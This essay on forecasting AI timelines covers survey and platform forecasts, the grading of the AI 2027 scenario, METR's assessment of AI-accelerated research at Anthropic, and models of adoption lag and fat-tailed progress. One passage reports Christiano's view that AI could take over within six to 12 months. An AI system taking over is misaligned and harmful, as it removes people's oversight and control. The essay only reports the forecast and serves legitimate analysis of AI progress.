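An older model shows how much one input can matter. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to match the human brain, and her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%. Over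 five years, those rates compound to 3.7-fold and 243-fold improvements. The 30% figure came mainly from one study of an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy gains.

### Surveys and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-term questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of FRI's April and May survey. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance that the date is 2050 or earlier gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their unconditional median is later than 2050.

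FRI's definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, FRI concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is evidence against the panel's capability forecasts, but benchmark scores don't show how long AI will take to reach that level in the hardest occupations.

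Forecasts for 2025 overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated revenue. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. AI companies earned about twice the revenue that respondents expected. Cotra's predictions, registered in December 2024, were also somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Anyone who expected capability to advance much faster than commercial use would have expected forecasts to be too low on benchmarks and too high on revenue.

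Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it points out that someone could predict equally high scores and still expect a later date, because they think benchmarks reveal less about the work that remains.

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, people predict events using published rules for deciding the answer. According to the RAND report, the community's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020. By 2025, AGI was about five years away on the platform's questions, implying a date around 2030, but in early 2026 the median was about 2033. On 26 July 2026 it was October 2032, with about 1,900 forecasters. The date moved later for a time while benchmark records kept rising. These trends are compatible because a forecast should move later whenever progress is slower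 than expected, even if that progress is fast.

Forecasting platforms have a good record on short-term questions, but nobody has a record on AGI. RAND also notes that platforms need events they can verify, which tends to make the target narrower and the predicted date earlier. Adding forecasters does not always improve accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with AI forecasting programs. A team of the ten best programs scored only 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored 12.08 below.

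### Grading "AI 2027"

A dated scenario contains many predictions, so people can check it long before its final date. It is also very unlikely to be right in every detail. If a story has 20 independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is 12%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland acknowledges this trade-off but thinks specific hypotheses are worth working through. The AI 2027 timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing.

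The group published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and graded its first predictions in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |

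The SWE-bench score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% but rose only 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted gain. Faulty tests may explain some of the shortfall. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model could have solved every problem correctly and still scored below 85%.

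The 65% figure also depends on how the graders combined the results. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the group preferred to average by category. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times the predicted pace, or 0.66 times when measured against the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that the very low score for AI's effect on research speed came mostly from a lower estimate of the starting point.

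By August the group estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Part of the increase may come from the new grading method, which left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

The scenario's predictions about deployment and politics had a mixed record. As predicted, AI assistants that book trips or order food struggled to gain wide use. But the group found no sign that China had merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and a survey showed that AI had not become more prominent to the public.

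### The revision of November 2026

The forecasts changed abruptly after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

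Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make checking harder but said the details could help others speed up.

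METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would make progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

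They now forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term refers to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new estimates vary by method, from February 2027 in the group's adjusted model to mid-2028 in its extrapolation from staff reports of productivity.

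In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that statements from the labs had already justified much of the change. He also notes that released models alone do not clearly show faster progress, apart from a step up at Claude Mythos. The acceleration appears when METR includes models Anthropic has not released.

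According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Such progress could still come in small steps, but it leaves little time for the visible economic change he had expected to come first.

METR's result is strong evidence that progress at one company has sped up, but the size of the speed-up is less certain. The result covers about a year, and its interval is wide, from 1.5 to 2.8. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up is between 1.4 and 2.4. In February, Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The new evidence favours acceleration but does not show how long it will last.

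### How wording changes the date

The central dates below differ by almost 90 years.

| Event | Source | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers alone are worth more to a company than the best human team without AI | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 |
| One system passes a conversation test, does well on a school mathematics exam and learns a video game | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
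| One system passes harder tests and can also assemble a model car with a robot | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | FRI experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

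The dates 2047 and 2116 both come from Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The RAND report treats the later date as including economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Most of the 69-year gap therefore seems to come from the wording of the questions. A year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164.

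None of the six events requires wide use, so even the earliest date can be compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow economic change. But their forecast conflicts with the view that superhuman researchers would quickly transform the rest of the economy.

A forecast can also depend on conditions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible. If companies paused and AI missed those dates, the pause might explain the miss. Vague terms also make a forecast hard to test. When Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to propose a testable definition before giving the prediction about a 6% chance.

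Thresholds can also be ambiguous in practice. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice its fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because AI has automated research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's evidence shows that the company already has. An estimate of 1.9 with a wide margin of error cannot show whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

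Even "a 16-hour task" is unclear without a description of the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, horizons are perhaps a half or a third as long as on METR's tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore manage a 320-hour software task that is easy to check, but only a five- to eight-hour task drawn from a company's ordinary work.

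### A two-stage forecast

A forecast of wide use needs a date for the capability and an estimate of the lag before most organisations rely on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the capability has a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, a 40% chance of arriving in 2029 and a 30% chance of arriving in 2032. Whatever the arrival date, there is a 20% chance that the lag is one year, a 50% chance that it is four years and a 30% chance that it is ten years.

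| Capability arrives | Chance | Wide use by 2033 | Wide use by 2033 if every lag is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| 2029 | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| 2032 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Overall | | 55% | 64% |

The overall figure in the third column is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the forecaster became certain that the capability would arrive in 2027, the chance of wide use by 2033 would rise only from 55% to 70%, because the ten-year lag would still be possible. Much of the uncertainty about deployment would therefore remain even if every dispute about capability were resolved.

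The calculation changes if more capable systems also shorten the lag, for example by helping firms redesign their work. An early arrival might then indicate fast progress that will also speed up adoption. Suppose the lags are half as long if the capability arrives in 2027, unchanged if it arrives in 2029 and twice as long if it arrives in 2032.

| Chance of wide use | By 2030 | By 2033 | By 2037 |
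|---|---|---|---|
| Lag does not depend on arrival | 14% | 55% | 79% |
| Early arrival shortens the lag, late arrival lengthens it | 29% | 58% | 64% |

The chance for 2033 barely changes, but both very early and very late use become more likely. A forecaster who estimates the two stages separately and assumes they are independent would miss this.

The connection between arrival date and lag also affects what forecasters can infer about capability from economic data. Suppose that nobody outside a laboratory knows whether the capability exists, and it is still not widely used at the end of 2030. If the lag does not depend on the arrival date, the chance that the capability arrived in 2027 falls only from 30% to 28%. If early arrival shortens the lag, the chance falls to 13%. The lack of wide use is therefore good evidence against an early breakthrough only for someone who thinks a breakthrough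 would spread quickly.

### Rare large gains and trend lines

If progress depends partly on rare large gains, a quiet period is weak evidence that none is coming. Suppose a major breakthrough has a 5% chance each year. Five years would pass without one 77% of the time. A forecaster who initially gave this view a 50% chance, and the view that breakthroughs never happen the other 50%, should still give the first view a 44% chance after five quiet years.

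The largest gain so far is also a poor guide to the next record. With a tail like the one fitted to Bing's experiments in 2019, a gain that beats the old record has a 40% chance of being at least twice that record. Averaging 100 times as many gains makes the relative error only about three times smaller with Bing's tail, compared with about ten times smaller with thin tails.

A trend line therefore needs wide, asymmetrical error bands. If an index rises 14 points a year and has a 10% chance each year of an extra 14-point gain, the line predicts a rise of 70 points over five years, but there is a 41% chance of at least 84. Forecasters who fit the line to a period without an extra gain would see no sign of that risk. AI capability may not have such fat tails, but the ECI has too few record-setting models to rule them out.

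The sum of many small gains can be predictable even when each gain is not. Suppose engineers make 1,000 improvements that average 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2%. Without compounding, their expected total is 100%, with a standard deviation of only 6.3 percentage points, because lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel out. They cancel out only if the gains are nearly independent and no single gain is large compared with the total. If each pair of gains has a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because they all depend on the same supply of chips, the standard deviation rises to 64 points.

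A mature search engine comes close to meeting these conditions as long as its engineers keep testing ideas at the same rate and do not replace it with a new kind of product.

### Observations that would separate the views

| Question | Measure | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Has progress sped up across the field? | Best ECI score, including unreleased models tested by outsiders | About 27 points a year if the whole field speeds up 1.9-fold, against 14 at the earlier pace |
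| Do the largest advances come as jumps? | Size of each new record, in years of earlier progress | One release worth ten years or more |
| Is AI taking over AI research? | Share of research that AI leads, rated by outsiders | More than half, which RAND suggests as a reason to rethink long timelines |
| Do better models shorten the lag? | Time from reliable performance in a field to reorganised work at most of its firms | Shorter lags in fields where AI becomes reliable later |
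| Is heavy use spreading? | Working hours saved outside computer occupations | Growth as fast as in computer occupations |
| Do small platform gains add up? | Users kept on the old version for a year, compared with everyone else | A difference close to the sum of the separate test results |

The ECI measure works only if outsiders can test unreleased models. Knowing when models finish training would also help, because a longer delay before release can hide an acceleration.

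The lag between capability and adoption is hard to measure because someone has to decide when AI became reliable enough for a field. Researchers should set that threshold in advance. If they choose it after firms have adopted AI, they may place it just before adoption and find a short lag everywhere. They should also compare similar fields, since software firms can reorganise faster than hospitals regardless of how good the AI is.
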